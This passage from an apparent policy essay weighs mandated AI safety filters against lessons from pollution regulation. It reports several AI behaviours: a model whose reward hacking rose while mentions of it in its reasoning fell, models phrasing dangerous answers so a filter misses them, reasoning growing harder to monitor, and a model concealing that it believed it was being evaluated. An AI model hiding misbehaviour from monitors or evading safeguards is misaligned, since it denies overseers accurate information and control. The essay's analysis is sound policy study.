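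Google found a more serious problem with measuring safety by what is easy to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. The shortcuts were cases of "reward hacking," in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

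| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26 percent |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Share of hacks it did not mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

The problem got worse, but anyone who judged the model by its words would have seen a large improvement. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Both findings come from small-scale work, since Google's run was not part of any production model.

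The filter rule could create a similar problem. Blocked answers annoy customers, so a developer might train its model to trigger the filter less often. The model could learn to do this by avoiding dangerous answers or by phrasing them in ways the filter misses. This prediction is based on Google's result and has no parallel in pollution control.

### What happens to other lines of research

The 1979 coal-plant rule reduced interest in coal cleaning because cleaning alone no longer met the law. Other safeguards alone would likewise not meet the filter rule. A developer might prefer to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or to monitor the model's internal activity, but it would still have to build and maintain a text classifier.

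How much research would shift depends partly on how scarce researchers are, and automated research may make that scarcity less of a constraint than it was for coal. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. On the seven behaviors for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human method. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas. Still, a developer with such agents could work on the required filter and explore alternatives at the same time.

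However, the agents need a benchmark to work toward, so research on dangers that nobody can yet measure still depends on scarce human researchers. A filter mandate that drew those researchers into compliance work could do more harm than we would expect from the low cost of automated research.

The agents also concentrated on familiar approaches, even though no law required it. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique. But on two other behaviors, they switched techniques when another one scored better. A rule that set only a required score would allow such a switch, unlike a rule that named the technique.

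Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, illustrates how quickly experts can change their minds about a technique. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, described progress with sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognizable concepts in a model's internal activity. Researchers had used it to find more than 30 million concepts in one commercial model. Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

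The field's priorities soon changed:

- In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.
- In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic had already used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release.
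- In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from trying to understand models fully toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

If lawmakers had required every developer to map its model's concepts with sparse autoencoders, many researchers would have had to keep using that method while the leading teams moved on. Amodei opposed mandating interpretability tests at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require, and he preferred requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. He runs a company that such a mandate would cover, but later events support his point about timing. The older research was not necessarily wasted, since the newer work may build on it and Lindsey attributes the shift partly to urgent practical needs, such as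 investigating misbehavior by current models.

### A market with few buyers

A firm requirement can also bring inventors into a field, as the 1970 Clean Air Act did for sulfur dioxide control. That worked partly because many power plants needed equipment they did not make. The filter rule would cover only a few leading developers, who have the skills to write their own classifiers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. An independent filter maker might therefore have few potential customers. If the law instead applied to every business that offers a chatbot, thousands of firms might need to buy a filter.

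Testing may be a better market for outsiders, because a developer has an interest in passing its own tests. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. They propose similar standards for AI agents, checked by accredited auditors.

The ratchet effect is a greater concern when developers invent their own controls, because a developer that demonstrates a 99 percent effective filter may then face a stricter rule. Competition could weaken the resulting incentive to hold back, but in Puller's model it stopped doing so once most research leaked to rivals. The same may happen in AI, since software is easy to copy.

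Developers' behavior is more encouraging than the model. Chen and colleagues published their code, as did Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, although both groups included Anthropic researchers. Evidently, at least some safety research does not depend on keeping an advantage over competitors.

Easy copying also makes a mandate more useful for spreading a good method. A chlorine plant had to stop production to convert to cleaner cells, and few plants converted. By contrast, a developer can add a filter to its online service and protect all of its users at once. It can't do this for people who have already downloaded a model's files, because they can run the model without the filter. If the rule made new models much less convenient, some users might stay with the old ones, just as exemptions kept old coal boilers running.

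### A fixed test against changing attacks

EPA left its 1982 wastewater limits for power plants in place for 33 years. An AI rule could become outdated much sooner. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a regulator wrote a test for agents that could do one-hour tasks, two years later the regulator would be applying it to agents that could do 64-hour tasks.

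An outdated pollution limit usually means only that plants miss a chance to pollute less, but an AI safety filter can also become less effective while its test score stays the same, because people who want dangerous answers look for ways around it.

Suppose the filter blocks 95 percent of the answers that familiar attacks produce but only 60 percent of those from a new kind. If a share s of attackers use the new kind, the filter blocks

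0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s

It blocks 77.5 percent when half of them have switched and 60 percent when all have, though it still scores 95 on the regulator's old test.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately evaluates how much misuse the model's safeguards cover and how well they resist deliberate attack. The hypothetical test set would mainly measure coverage. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks is closer to what a regulator would need, because it can look for new attacks as the filter changes. Anthropic expects that it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those its earlier methods could imitate.

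Safeguards can also become outdated when models change. Many developers look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey warns that this may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A law that required this specific technique would have become less useful with the next model.

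### Testing a new safeguard beside the old one

A first trial is much safer with software than it was for the bakery with the untried heat exchanger. A developer could run a new monitor alongside the required filter, without letting the monitor block anything, and compare the results. If the monitor failed, the filter would still protect users and the developer would be complying with the law.

If the law accepts only text classifiers, a developer that wants to replace its filter with the new monitor must keep paying to run a classifier too. If it uses both systems to block answers, it will also block more harmless ones. Two safeguards that each wrongly block 1 harmless answer in 1,000 would together block about 2 in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated. The monitor therefore has to be good enough to justify its full cost as an addition to the classifier, even though it might easily have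 been worthwhile as a replacement.

Requiring approval before use would bring back much of the bakery's problem. Chen and colleagues' agents could train a small model with a new method in about 30 minutes, so a six-month review would take far longer than inventing the method. Some of that time might be useful, though, because Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that finding them reliably can take many long runs.

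### When a required technique is worth its cost

Taxes and caps, the usual alternatives to requiring a technique, depend on measurement. To tax dangerous answers, the government would have to count the ones that got past the filter, which are the ones the developer failed to notice. A cap on total risk from loss of control would be even harder to enforce, because no instrument measures that risk. For such dangers, the realistic alternative to a required technique may be a process rule or no rule.

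The Clean Air Act lets EPA require specific equipment or practices when a numerical emission limit isn't feasible. Lawmakers could copy this exception for AI, requiring a safety technique only until regulators can measure the result it is meant to achieve.

Some AI harms could also be irreversible. Congress could delay the car standards and still get cleaner cars a few years later, but improving an AI model's filter would not undo a deadly epidemic that the model had already helped someone cause. A mandate can therefore reduce total risk even if it slows research.

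Suppose that without a rule, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 1,000 each year for three years, until a better safeguard arrives and lowers it to 0.5 in 1,000. A mandatory filter would lower the chance to 1 in 1,000 immediately but delay the better safeguard. Adding up the yearly chances over ten years gives:

| Policy | Chance over ten years, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 9.5 |
| Effective filter, better safeguard delayed two years | 7.5 |
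| Effective filter, better safeguard delayed six years | 9.5 |
| Filter that only passes the test, better safeguard delayed two years | 12.5 |

With these invented figures, an effective filter is worth requiring unless it delays the better safeguard by more than six years, and a filter that improves only the test score is never worth requiring. The case for a mandate therefore depends much more on whether the technique works in practice than on whether the rule slows innovation somewhat. The results on single benchmarks are important because they bear on whether a technique works in practice.

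### Ways to rewrite the filter rule

Lawmakers could drop the words "text classifier" and require only a result. Independent testers would attack the developer's whole system, with any safeguards it chose, and the developer would have to keep the rate of successful attacks below a set limit. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest using several tests, holding one back entirely and limiting how often developers can check their scores. An outcome test would give new methods a fair chance, but it cannot cover dangers for which nobody has built a test. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which would make good behavior in the test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

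Liability would work more like a price. A developer that had to pay for the harm its model caused would gain from every reduction in risk, including those beyond 95 percent. For example, a safeguard that lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion harm from 2 to 1 percent would save $10 million a year on average, so the developer would buy it if it cost $5 million. But if victims could prove their case only 30 percent of the time, the saving would fall to $3 million and the developer would not buy it. Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company with $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage.

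Insurance could turn the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit into an annual premium for the developer. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, propose that insurers use test scores to set premiums and perhaps require certain standards as a condition of coverage. They acknowledge that ordinary policies now cover most AI risk without pricing it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. Records of past losses will lag behind the technology, and one faulty model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. For risks on the scale of a biological attack or loss of control, Trout and colleagues think special institutions and government support will be necessary. An insurer that relied on a single benchmark would have the same problem as a regulator that did.

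An equivalence clause would keep the classifier as the default but let a developer use something else that worked as well. The EU's marking code already has such a clause. Its usefulness would depend on how it defined "as well." The hypothetical test consists of finished answers, which any text filter can read, but it could not assess a monitor that has to observe the model's internal activity while the model writes. The first developer to use the clause would also bear the cost of proving equivalence, a burden that discouraged applicants for EPA's innovation waivers. A deadline for the regulator's decision would help, as would letting other developers rely on an earlier approval.

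An expiry date prevents a rule from staying in force only because the regulator has not acted. If the classifier requirement ended after two years unless renewed, officials would have to justify keeping it. But if they did nothing, the protection would end. If EPA's 1982 wastewater limits had expired on a set date, power plants might have had no national limits until 2015. A safer version would end only the requirement to use a text classifier and keep the duty to block dangerous answers. Short expiry dates would still make the market less attractive to independent suppliers, who might not recover their costs before the rule ended.

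With scheduled revision, the regulator might replace the test set every six months and announce in advance that the required score would rise from 95 to 97 and then 99 percent. Developers would have a reason to prepare, and the ratchet effect would be weaker because the increases would not depend on whether a developer revealed a better filter. But the regulator would have to guess what will be possible, and California's zero-emission mandate showed that such a guess can be badly wrong. Scores would also be hard to compare over time, since blocking 97 percent of new attacks may be harder than blocking 99 percent of old ones. A schedule also does not guarantee revision, as EPA has often reviewed water standards without changing them.

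Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest building standards from separate parts, each with a version number, so that regulators can update one without reopening the rest. Regulators could then replace the filter rule's test set without asking the legislature to amend the law. They also point out that a standard can become mandatory through government purchasing, as happened with lists of a software product's components. An agency could first require the newest test in its own contracts, creating some demand before the rule applied to everyone.

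Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture technical standards to shut out smaller competitors. The risk is high for the filter test because the largest developers see the most attacks and would be the obvious source of new test questions. They could favor attacks that their own filters already stop. A regulator could reduce this risk by also collecting attacks from independent researchers and smaller companies, but it would need enough expertise to judge which attacks matter.
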